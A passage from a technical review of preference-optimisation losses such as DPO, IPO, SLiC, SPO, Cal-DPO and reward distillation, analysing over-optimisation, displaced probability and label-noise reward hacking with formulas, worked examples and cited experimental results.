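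Some of this correlation would arise without any preference for length. On a policy's own responses, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total tends to grow as responses get longer. The comparison between models is still informative, and it also suggests that length isn't the main cause of the later decline, because length mattered most at small KL divergences, where over-optimisation was mildest.

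Newer models also write more after DPO. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) report in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* that DPO lengthened Mistral-7B's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 71% compared with supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-2-13B's by 26%. With R-DPO, the increases were still 61% and 24%. But DPO also raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 2.5% to 9.7%, so its answers got better as well as longer. These figures describe finished models, so they can't show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

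Yang and colleagues attribute the verbosity to what they call neuron collapse, in which the weight vectors of different neurons point in increasingly similar directions. Their measure of collapse fell during supervised fine-tuning and rose during DPO, especially at small β. A smaller β also lets the policy move further from the reference model, so collapse and verbosity could both result from that movement.

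They also tried to prevent collapse with a method that rotates all the neurons in a layer together, which preserves the angles between them. Mistral's answers were 23% shorter than with DPO, and its length-controlled win rate rose to 11.4%. However, this method trains very few parameters, and DPO with LoRA, which also trains few, produced even shorter answers, though with a win rate of only 6.2%. Preserving the angles may have helped quality, but the shorter answers could come from training fewer parameters.

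### Accurate rankings, poor responses

For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between how accurately a policy's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs and the policy's win rate. This suggests that the implicit reward is a poor guide to response quality. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size. Training loss did not predict win rate any better than ranking accuracy did.

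Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of this mismatch in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained Pythia-1B to distinguish valid Hamiltonian cycles from invalid ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. As an implicit reward model, Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than an explicit reward model built on the same language model, but it couldn't generate a single valid cycle.

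A response can have a high implicit reward and still almost never appear, because the implicit reward measures how much the response's probability has changed since the start of training. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 over another response means that its odds relative to that response have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A correct answer that started with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can become 22,000 times more likely and still have a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

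A reward model may also rank familiar wording accurately but fail on new wording. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

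An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the whole response. If only that last scoring step is trainable, one update on a pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

⟨H_new, H_w − H_l⟩

where H is the embedding of each response. A paraphrase usually has an embedding similar to the original's, so it gains reward too. The implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens. When two different tokens could each take the other's place, raising the probability of one often lowers that of the other, even if they mean the same thing.

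The effect can be derived exactly for single-token responses. If only the unembeddings are trainable, the DPO gradient changes just the unembeddings of the two tokens in the pair. The difference in implicit reward between any two unseen tokens therefore never changes, and Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%.

The paraphrase experiment used only eight training responses, which made it easy for the models to rely on wording. Razin and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward models again did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, and somewhat worse on ordinary test pairs. The implicit models did about as well as the explicit ones, or better, on mathematics and code, which differed from the training data in subject as well as wording.

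An earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), also found a modest gap, with accuracy falling by 3% on average and by at most 7% across five out-of-distribution settings. Even small errors can matter in DPO, because the implicit reward comes directly from the policy's probabilities. If the reward for a good paraphrase is too low relative to other answers, the policy also becomes relatively less likely to write that paraphrase.

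### Responses outside the data

Rafailov and colleagues also explain in general how policies like the displaced one can reach the minimum loss. They represent each comparison as a vector with an entry for every possible response: +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the rest. The loss depends on the policy only through the inner products of these vectors with the policy's log-ratios, so any change in the log-ratios that preserves all the inner products also preserves the loss. Such changes form the null space of the comparisons.

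Their proposition states that infinitely many policies can reach the minimum loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. It requires that some change in the null space affects only responses in the data, and that every prompt has at least one response outside the data.

Their example has three responses. One label prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and no label mentions y₃. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimise it, but so do 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. In the limit where the first two probabilities shrink to zero, the policy always gives y₃, which nobody evaluated.

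A single comparison is enough to meet the null-space requirement, as the displaced policy shows. Rafailov and colleagues consider the requirement hard to meet and use conflicting labels to satisfy it, but those labels are needed only to give the loss a finite minimum. The problem is therefore more general than their discussion suggests.

One experiment tested where training ends up, using a toy language whose responses are paths through a tree with three choices at each step. A small recurrent network was trained on three paths with supervised fine-tuning, then on a single preference pair. A substantial share of the probability moved to a few paths outside the data with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Results varied between repeated DPO runs, as one would expect if the loss does not determine where the probability goes. One preference pair is an extreme case, but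 real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest another way in which unseen tokens could affect the policy. A language model's logits can be read as estimates of future reward, in which the value of a partial response combines the values of all possible next tokens:

V = β ln Σ π_ref(token) exp(v(token)/β)

Suppose the familiar tokens have a value of 0 and a combined reference probability of 0.99, while an unseen token has a probability of 0.01 and a mistaken value of 1. The mistake raises V by only 0.017 at β = 1, but by 0.54 at β = 0.1. This could explain why small β makes over-optimisation worse, but the paper does not test the idea directly.

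Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO is more exposed to this problem than RLHF with PPO. According to their theorem, every policy that PPO can produce from a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but DPO's minimisers also include policies that PPO can't produce. In their example, the reference model gives responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference label favours y₁ over y₂. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't produce this policy because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never gives.

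This example requires y₃'s reference probability to be exactly zero, but a language model normally gives every response some probability. If that probability were one in a million and β were 1, RLHF would reach the same policy with a reward about 15.3 higher for y₃ than for y₁. A reward model could assign that reward and still fit the label perfectly, because the label doesn't involve y₃. When the reference model gives every response some probability and the reward model can take any form, the two methods have the same set of solutions.

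DPO and PPO can still reach different solutions in training. PPO generates responses and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO computes its loss only on responses in the data. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO and the learned reward model both overrated some unseen responses. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

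PPO also beat DPO in all of the paper's dialogue and coding experiments with language models. DPO's results depended heavily on how closely the preference data resembled the model's own outputs. These results support the concern about unseen responses, but comparing two complete training methods can't isolate the cause.

### Misleading labels on rare responses

Responses in the dataset can also lead to reward hacking if people have compared them only a few times. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking that result from chance. In Type I, a poor response with little data looks better than it is, and the policy gives it too much probability. In Type II, a good response with little data looks worse than it is, and training worsens a model that already gave that response.

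In the running example, C wins a single comparison with A 20% of the time. When it does, DPO raises the odds of C relative to A. This is Type I reward hacking if C is the response with little data, and Type II if A is.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant without a reference model) are vulnerable to both types of reward hacking. For Type I, they construct problems with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1, where most of the data cover the best responses. Even so, with probability at least 1/[e(1 + e)], or about 10%, the trained policy's expected reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. For Type II, the reference model is already the best available policy, and training lowers the expected reward by more than 0.1 with the same minimum probability. The Type II result also applies to DPO with an added supervised term and, under some settings,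 to χPO, which uses a stronger penalty than KL divergence.

The policies in these proofs can't become extreme because each response has a score between 0 and 1. The odds between any two responses are at most e, and no probability can fall below 1/(1 + 2e), or about 15.5%. Reward hacking can therefore happen at a small KL divergence and without large margins. The proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how often they affect a language model trained on thousands of related pairs.

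### Are large gradients involved?

Tan's experiments compare finished models by GPT-4 win rate, without tracking quality or gradients during training, so they can't test whether large gradients cause reward hacking.

Several results show that reward hacking can occur without such gradients. Best-of-n sampling over-optimises a reward model without updating the policy at all. In Rashidinejad and Tian's constructions, no response's probability gets near zero. SLiC is closer to the case that Tan describes. Its gradient, even with respect to probability, is exactly zero for any pair with a margin above 1, yet it over-optimised about as much as DPO.

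*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) stress-tests MADPO, a method that uses a reward model to adjust how strongly DPO learns from each pair. The paper reports gradient norms for Qwen 2.5 7B trained without gradient clipping on data in which 30% of the labels were deliberately reversed. Without a cap on the adjustment, MADPO's gradient norm jumped by orders of magnitude, while the norms for ordinary DPO and capped MADPO remained stable. Reversed labels can mislead a policy in the way Rashidinejad and Tian describe, but they did not make DPO's gradients explode in this test. The test did not measure whether the policies hacked their rewards.

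Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type II hacking reduces gradients by gradually adjusting the labels of untrustworthy pairs until those pairs have little influence on training. Its purpose is to stop the policy from learning a false preference, which can do harm even when the gradient is small.

None of these experiments measures both gradient norms and response quality in the same DPO run, so a link between them remains possible. Updates that are too large can damage a model, but if they also worsen the preference loss, the result is ordinary training instability rather than reward hacking. To show that large gradients cause reward hacking, researchers would have to limit them and find that quality declines less at the same KL divergence.

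## Do losses with a finite target margin prevent these failures?

The DPO loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO, the hinge loss and Tan's SPO instead reach their minimum at a finite margin, using the same target for every pair. This stops a single label from driving the margin to infinity. But a fixed target matches the RLHF optimum only for pairs that happen to have the right reward difference, and it doesn't control how much probability goes to responses outside the pair.

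### IPO replaces rewards with win rates

Azar and colleagues start from an objective that is more general than RLHF's. Each response y from the policy meets an opponent y′ drawn from μ, the distribution that produced the data, and the policy maximises

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. If Ψ(q) = ln[q/(1 − q)] and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, Ψ converts each preference probability to a reward difference, and the optimal policy is the same as in RLHF. This Ψ goes to infinity as q approaches 1, which is why unanimous labels outweigh the KL penalty.

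IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, uses Ψ(q) = q. A response's reward is then its average win rate g(y) against μ, which lies between 0 and 1. The derivation of the RLHF optimum carries over, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / Z

h = [g(y_w) − g(y_l)] / τ

Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so IPO's log-ratio gap never exceeds 1/τ, and a larger τ always keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In the running example, A's win rate is 30 points higher than B's against every opponent. When the opponent is A, the rates are 50% for A and 20% for B, and when it is B or C, they are 80% and 50%. With τ = 1, the gap is therefore 0.3.

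Training has to work from recorded labels, because nobody knows the true win rates. Each label enters the loss in both orders, once as a win with a target of 1/τ and once as a defeat with a target of 0:

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = [h − 1/(2τ)]² + constant

Azar and colleagues prove that, averaged over the labels people would give, this loss has the same minimum as the win-rate formula. With the margin X = τh, the loss is proportional to (X − ½)². Rafailov and colleagues used the form (X − 1)² in their study of over-optimisation, which is equivalent if X = βh and β = 2τ.

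### Small experiments with IPO

In the simplest test, there are two responses, the reference model is uniform, and people always prefer the first response. The optimal policy under DPO gives that response probability 1 at every τ, while under IPO the probability is σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues also trained IPO on the three-response problem in which DPO ended up always choosing the winner. With a strong penalty, the IPO policy did not become deterministic. The responses' average win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so the optimal IPO policy chooses the winner 45% of the time when the penalty strength τ is 1 and 96% of the time when τ is 0.1.

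In one experiment, DPO reportedly eliminated a response that never wins, while IPO lowered its probability only gradually as τ fell. These results are harder to interpret because the dataset printed for the experiment can't have produced them. It contains only two conflicting labels comparing the other two responses, and neither loss would change the third response's logit on those labels.

The last experiment has four responses whose preferences partly form a cycle. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the response with the highest average win rate, 69%, while DPO favoured one that wins only 50% overall but beats one opponent 99% of the time. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to its sensitivity to near-certain preferences. But when every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards always rank responses by their total wins. DPO's population loss therefore favours the same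 response as IPO here, and its different choice in the experiment must have another cause, such as sampling noise or incomplete training.

Fisch and colleagues show that IPO also has a flaw of its own. Suppose the data contains one label for the first response over the second and one for the second over the third. IPO then separates the first and third responses by twice its target gap. Adding a label for the first over the third should increase confidence in this order, but it reduces the separation to 4/3 of the target gap, because IPO now pulls this pair towards the same target as the others.

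### The hinge loss stops at its target

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − X), has a slope of −1 below a margin of 1 and zero above it, so it doesn't pull back a pair that overshoots. For any agreement rate strictly between 50% and 100%, the population loss has its minimum at exactly X = 1. A model trained with this loss can therefore learn which response most people prefer, but not how large that majority is.

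Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use this version of the loss, which measures the margin relative to the reference model. The original method did not. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used

L = max(0, δ − ln π(y_w) + ln π(y_l)) − λ ln π(y_target)

The first term requires the log-probability of the preferred response to exceed that of the rejected one by δ. The second, a supervised term weighted by λ, keeps the model close to its starting point by training it on a reference summary or the best of its own samples.

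Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, using a hinge loss with δ = 1 and a supervised term. When they trained it directly on human-labelled pairs, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer despite the finite margin and the supervised term. The checkpoint they selected with a separate ranking model averaged 41 words per summary, compared with 24 before preference training. Training on the model's own samples, ranked by another model, was stable and produced summaries of about 38 words. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the length kept growing in the first case because the human-labelled summaries, which came from other models, were too unlike the policy's own.

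### Tan's SPO

Tan starts from the condition that holds at the RLHF optimum, h = [r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β. The reward difference is unknown, so Tan absorbs it into β and gives every pair the target h = 1/β. This amounts to assuming that every pair has a reward difference of 1, or that about 73% of people agree on it. The loss is

L = −X exp(−X) − u exp(−u)

where u = α ln[π_ref(y_l)/π(y_l)] and α is a second constant. The main term is lowest at X = 1. The second term concerns only the rejected response and is lowest at u = 1, when that response's probability has fallen to exp(−1/α) of its reference value.

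Together the two terms also determine what happens to the preferred response. At the minimum for one label,

ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] = 1/β − 1/α

If α equals β, the preferred response ends with the probability it started with. If α is smaller than β, the preferred response becomes less likely.

With one label for A over B and α = β = 1, SPO leaves A's probability at 0.5, lowers B's from 0.4 to 0.147, and raises C's from 0.1 to 0.353. The expected reward is no higher than the reference model's, and the RLHF objective drops from 0.693 to 0.395. With α = 1.5, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.10, and the objective is 0.875, close to its maximum of 0.916. SPO's result can therefore depend heavily on α, and Tan does not report the value used.

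### Where each loss reaches its minimum

The table gives the log-ratio gap that each loss favours for A over B, with β = τ = 1.

| | One label for A | 80% of labels for A |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| DPO | infinite | 1.39 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hinge loss | 1 or more | 1 |
| SPO, main term | 1 | 0.34 |

In this example, only DPO reaches the RLHF optimum, and only when the labels reflect how often people disagree. More complete data move IPO and SPO further from it. For SPO, this happens because labels for A have zero slope at a margin of 1, while each label for B has a slope of 2e, or about 5.4, that pushes the margin down. A few labels for B can therefore lower the margin a lot.

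Changing τ can't make IPO match the RLHF optimum everywhere. For a pair with agreement rate p that is compared in isolation, IPO's gap is

h = (p − ½)/τ

Near an even split, the RLHF gap is about 4(p − ½)/β, so setting τ = β/4 makes IPO's gap nearly equal to it. With β = 1, the IPO and RLHF gaps are 0.40 and 0.41 at 60% agreement, 1.2 and 1.39 at 80%, and 1.96 and 4.60 at 99%. If each pair has only one label, IPO's target gap at this τ is 2 for every pair, including B and C, which should have a gap of zero.

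This isn't a mistake in IPO, because Azar and colleagues designed it to optimise win rates instead of Bradley–Terry rewards. But Tan presents SPO's target as consistent with RLHF theory, and the target is consistent only when the reward difference is 1.

### Slopes on wrongly ordered pairs

The slope with respect to X multiplies the parameter gradient, so differences in slope directly affect training. A margin of −5 means the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one.

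| | X = −5 | X = 0 | X = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.99 | −0.5 | −0.007 |
| IPO, as (X − ½)² | −11 | −1 | +9 |
| Hinge loss | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| SPO, main term | −890 | −1 | +0.03 |

DPO's slope never exceeds 1 in size. IPO's grows in proportion to the distance from its target, and SPO's grows exponentially on wrongly ordered pairs:

dL/dX = (X − 1) exp(−X)

At X = −5, SPO weights a pair about 900 times as heavily as DPO. A single such pair, perhaps a mislabeled one, could dominate the update for a whole batch.

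Every margin starts at zero, so a pair reaches −5 only if training on other pairs lowers its margin. At β = 0.1, that margin corresponds to a log-ratio gap of −50, which for two 500-token responses is an average difference of just 0.1 per token. The uncapped weights that made gradients jump in the stress test of *Margin Adaptive DPO* also grew exponentially on wrongly ordered pairs, although they depended on a reward model's margin instead of the policy's.

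Above the target, SPO has the opposite weakness. Its slope peaks at 0.135 when X = 2 and falls to 0.0004 at X = 10. IPO pulls a margin back harder the further it overshoots, but SPO barely enforces its finite target on pairs that have gone far past it. Tan considers this an advantage because it avoids penalising the model for being "too confident".

### SPO's gradient with respect to probability

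Tan's main argument for SPO is that its gradient, unlike DPO's, goes to zero as the rejected response's probability does. With respect to that probability, the gradient of SPO's main term is

dL/dπ(y_l) = −β(X − 1) exp(−X) / π(y_l)

Tan argues that exp(−X) shrinks much faster than 1/π(y_l) grows. But X contains β times a logarithm of π(y_l), which makes the exponential an ordinary power:

exp(−X) = {π(y_l) π_ref(y_w) / [π_ref(y_l) π(y_w)]}^β

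If the preferred response's probability is fixed, the whole gradient is proportional to −(X − 1) π(y_l)^(β−1). As π(y_l) approaches zero, the gradient's size goes to infinity for β below 1, slightly faster than DPO's because of the extra factor of X − 1. It also goes to infinity at β = 1, but slowly. For β above 1 it goes to zero, as DPO's does. SPO's second term has the same divergence problem when α is 1 or less.

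In the earlier example with β = 0.1, once the rejected response's probability has fallen to 10⁻²⁰, the gradient of SPO's main term with respect to that probability is −1.3 × 10¹⁸, slightly larger in magnitude than DPO's. The gradient with respect to the log-probability is only −0.013. So SPO doesn't remove the divergence that Tan describes, but that divergence would not destabilise the parameter updates. SPO's exponential slope on wrongly ordered pairs is a more realistic risk because it carries over to the parameter updates.

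### SPO's win rates

Tan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset of conversations, then trained each on UltraFeedback separately with DPO and SPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, SPO won 56.50% of comparisons with DPO for Qwen and 53.73% for Llama. Against the fine-tuned starting models, SPO won 95.15% for Qwen and 93.68% for Llama, while DPO won 91.70% and 91.46%.

These results are encouraging but give little evidence of why SPO did better. Tan doesn't report β, gradient norms, response probabilities, response lengths or KL divergence, and no experiment removes the second term to test the main one alone. Tan also doesn't report the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, 53.73% would differ from an even split only with about 690 comparisons or more, and 56.50% with about 230 or more.

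### Finite targets in larger experiments

The choice between a finite and an infinite target may matter less in training than the minimisers suggest. Tang and colleagues show that every smooth loss in their family resembles IPO while the policy is close to the reference model. For DPO, the approximation is

−ln σ(X) ≈ ln 2 − X/2 + X²/8

This expression has its minimum at X = 2. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves much like IPO with τ = β/4, although DPO's target margin is infinite.

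Tang and colleagues tested six losses on summarisation, including DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss and the hinge loss. They varied β, evaluated checkpoints throughout 20,000 training steps, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the summaries. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The best win rates were similar and occurred at similar KL divergences, but the best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for the logistic loss. In a second evaluation, which used the language model PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well once β was tuned.

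This comparison is stronger evidence than SPO's two win rates because it covers many losses and a wide range of settings. It suggests that a finite target mainly changes how fast a policy moves away from the reference model, and that changing β can have much the same effect. IPO's milder decline in Rafailov and colleagues' Pythia experiments is consistent with this, since IPO also kept the KL divergence lower.

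A finite margin doesn't limit the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues explain that these losses penalise large log-ratio gaps on the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty covers the responses that the policy generates. The two penalties change together near the reference model, but less closely at small β. In the running example, a policy can reach IPO's minimum for one label while giving C a probability of 0.926, A 0.05 and B 0.024. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum only if the data and the reference model cover the same responses. Razin and colleagues confirmed in one-token experiments that IPO can also displace preferred responses.

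### Offsets that look like targets

Some papers use the term "target margin" for a number γ inside the DPO loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form as

L = −ln σ(X − γ)

On one label, this loss still falls forever as X grows. Labels for either response carry the offset, so with an agreement rate of p the population loss is lowest at the margin where

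p σ(γ − X) = (1 − p) σ(γ + X)

For A and B with γ = 1, that margin is about 2.15 instead of 1.39. An offset like this makes the policy learn each preference more strongly, so it can't fix overshooting.

Choosing the offset separately for each pair doesn't change this. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) scales the offset with the strength of the preference, on the grounds that DPO uses only the preference's direction. Yang and colleagues' CPO method computes the offset from the reference model's probabilities and makes it larger when both responses are unlikely. CPO therefore needs no reward model, but its offset doesn't measure how much better the preferred response is.

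*ξ-DPO* (2026) returns to a squared loss with a finite target, which it applies to a ratio of log-probabilities:

L = {[ln p_w − ln p_l] / |ln p_w + ln p_l| − ξ}²

Here p_w and p_l are the scores used in place of the two responses' probabilities. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, so developers can choose ξ from the ratio's distribution before training, without also tuning β. But the odds can change while the ratio stays the same. Log-scores of −100 and −120 give a ratio of 0.09, and so do −200 and −240, although both are lower and the gap between them is twice as large.

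### Reward distillation sets a target for each pair

To reach the RLHF optimum, the target has to follow the reward difference of each pair. Tan mentions a squared loss that would do this but doesn't pursue it. Fisch and colleagues use that approach in reward distillation:

L = [r(y₁) − r(y₂) − X]²

The minimum is at X = r(y₁) − r(y₂), which is ln 4 for A and B if the reward is correct. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises this loss is the RLHF optimum for the reward r if r is finite, the reference model gives every response nonzero probability and the data cover every pair of responses. The proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. The pairs don't need preference labels at this stage because the reward model scores both responses.

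In practice, the reward model has to learn from the same limited labels as DPO. Its scores are always finite, and developers can regularise it separately from the policy, but the targets are only as accurate as those scores. Real data also never cover every pair, so even with perfect rewards, distillation may not stop probability from moving to unseen responses.

To guard against a poor reward model, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses several reward models. It matches whichever one the policy already fits best and adds a penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), for moving away from the reference model.

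They tested these methods on summarisation with a small PaLM 2 model. They relabelled the data with one reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The true reward favoured the longer summary 61% of the time, so the sets that favoured short summaries were misleading. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every version of distillation got a higher true reward than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble usually did best. Its five reward models were trained on subsets with different length biases, which requires knowing in advance which bias to expect. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

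Pair-specific targets helped most when the preference data were misleading, and their advantage over DPO was small on data without a deliberate bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the ensemble version beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

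### Cal-DPO sets a target for each response

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set targets for the two log-ratios separately. Write a for ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] and b for the same log-ratio of the rejected response. Their loss is

L = −ln σ(a − b) + [a − 1/(2β)]² + [b + 1/(2β)]²

The squared terms push the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down by equal amounts. A policy that makes both responses much less likely therefore has a high loss, even if the gap between them matches the target margin.

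The idea is to make each log-ratio equal r(y)/β. When only labels are available, Xiao and colleagues assign the preferred response a reward of ½ and the rejected one −½, so every pair has the same targets. The first term pushes the gap slightly further than the squared terms do. If both log-ratios can move freely, as they nearly can for long responses, the loss at β = 1 is lowest at h ≈ 1.23 for one label and at h ≈ 0.73 for labels that favour A 80% of the time.

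Using true rewards as targets would not necessarily solve the problem, because Xiao and colleagues' definition leaves out the normalising constant Z. At the RLHF optimum, the log-ratio is r(y)/β − ln Z. In the running example with β = 1, a log-ratio equal to A's reward would require multiplying A's probability of 0.5 by 4, which gives an impossible probability of 2. Adding the same number to every reward also changes all of Cal-DPO's targets but leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged. If B is labelled as preferred to C, Cal-DPO's fixed targets may also raise B's probability, while the RLHF optimum lowers it because A is better than both.

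Even so, the results were good. The first three columns below show benchmark scores for Zephyr-7B models trained on UltraFeedback. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and IFEval tests instruction following. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred Pythia-2.8B's answer to the chosen response in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Dialogue win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
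| Before preference training | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 | not reported |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 | 59.35 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 1.25 | 11.52 | 55.12 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 1.38 | 12.45 | 57.71 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 | 64.61 |

IPO and SLiC set a finite target only for the gap, and neither was consistently better than DPO. Cal-DPO, which also controls each response's own probability, had the best score in every column of the table. Xiao and colleagues attribute its advantage in mathematics to preventing the preferred response from becoming less likely. The table supports that explanation better than the idea that any finite margin would help, but it doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

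### Margin-adaptive DPO

*Margin Adaptive DPO* keeps DPO's logistic loss and multiplies it by a weight from a reward model. If Δ is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −w(Δ) ln σ(X), with w(Δ) = σ(cΔ)/σ(Δ)

The factor c is above 1 when the two rewards are close and below 1 when they are far apart. With correct rewards and the population loss, the paper derives the target

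X = cΔ

For A and B, c = 2 gives a target margin of ln 16, or 2.77, which is twice the margin at the RLHF optimum. The method reaches this target by giving labels for A a weight of 1.18 and labels for B a weight of 0.29. It therefore gives less weight to people who disagree with the reward model on a close pair.

On one label, however, the weight only rescales the loss, so the best margin is still infinite. The paper also caps the weight at 1 for labels that strongly contradict the reward model, to keep gradients stable. This cap invalidates the formula X = cΔ for pairs with large reward differences. For such a pair, the minimum of the population loss is at

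X = ln[σ(cΔ)(1 + exp(Δ))]

Since σ(cΔ) is at least ½ when Δ is positive, this margin is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) below the true reward difference. For example, with Δ = 8 and c = 0.5, the target is about 7.98 instead of the intended 4.

Margin-adaptive DPO still performed well in training. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with a language model judging 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders. Across sampling temperatures, its wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 65 to 68 against IPO. Its lead over β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, was only 2 to 11 points. For all methods, β was tuned over the same three values, but margin-adaptive DPO and β-DPO had further settings to tune.

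Testing the method's two parts separately suggests that finite targets were not the source of the gain. Using only the larger weights on close pairs gave a net win rate of 80% to 83% against the untrained Qwen model, compared with 42% to 45% for DPO. Using only the smaller weights on easy pairs gave 48% to 52%. Most of the improvement therefore came from aiming beyond the RLHF optimum on close pairs, where the reward model could indicate which labels were reliable.

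## Does it help to hold up the preferred response or ease off the rejected one?

Both responses can lose probability even when the gap between them has a finite target. Cal-DPO did better by giving each response its own target. Other repairs also treat the two responses differently, either by pushing the preferred one up harder or by pushing the rejected one down less. As before, a is ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] and b is the same log-ratio for the rejected response, so the DPO margin is X = β(a − b).

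### Adding a supervised term

The simplest repair adds the loss of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response:

L = −ln σ(X) − α ln π(y_w)

Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response with weight α increases the upward push on ln π(y_w) from βσ(−X) to βσ(−X) + α and leaves the push on the rejected response unchanged. It also makes the total loss sensitive to displacement. In the running example, the RLHF optimum and the displaced policy that mostly answers C have the same population DPO loss, 0.500, but their average supervised losses are 0.545 and 3.318, respectively.

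The weight α is hard to choose because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while α stays constant. Cho and colleagues point out that at the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised term's gradient on the preferred response is at least ten times as large as DPO's. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with these settings for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. The probability of the preferred responses rose towards 100%, and the policy moved far from the reference model. So many passes exaggerate the effect, but the same trend is expected from the loss, which for a single preference label is lowest at π(y_w) = 1 for any positive α.

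### The supervised term as a safeguard

Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the supervised term also protects against over-optimisation. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization, sets α = ηβ, where η is a positive constant. The argument starts from a policy that prepares for the worst reward function still compatible with the labels:

max over π, min over r: η{E_π[r] − E_w[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)} + L(r)

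E_π averages over the policy's responses, E_w over the preferred responses in the data, and L(r) is the logistic loss of the reward function on the labelled pairs. If a policy moves to responses outside the data, an adversary can give those responses low rewards without fitting the labels any worse.

Suppose that the maximum and minimum can change places. For each reward function, the best policy is then the RLHF optimum, and its reward minus the KL penalty is β ln Z. The average reward of the preferred responses is βE_w[ln π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. The two β ln Z terms cancel, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss. What remains, up to a constant, is

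L = DPO loss − ηβ E_w[ln π(y)]

which is DPO with a supervised term. The safeguard works against overrated responses that nobody compared. It does less for good responses with too little data, and Rashidinejad and Tian's proof of Type II reward hacking covers DPO with a supervised term. The resulting policy is the RLHF optimum for a deliberately pessimistic reward, so it matches the optimum for the true reward only if η shrinks as labels accumulate.

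### Penalising a fall in the preferred response

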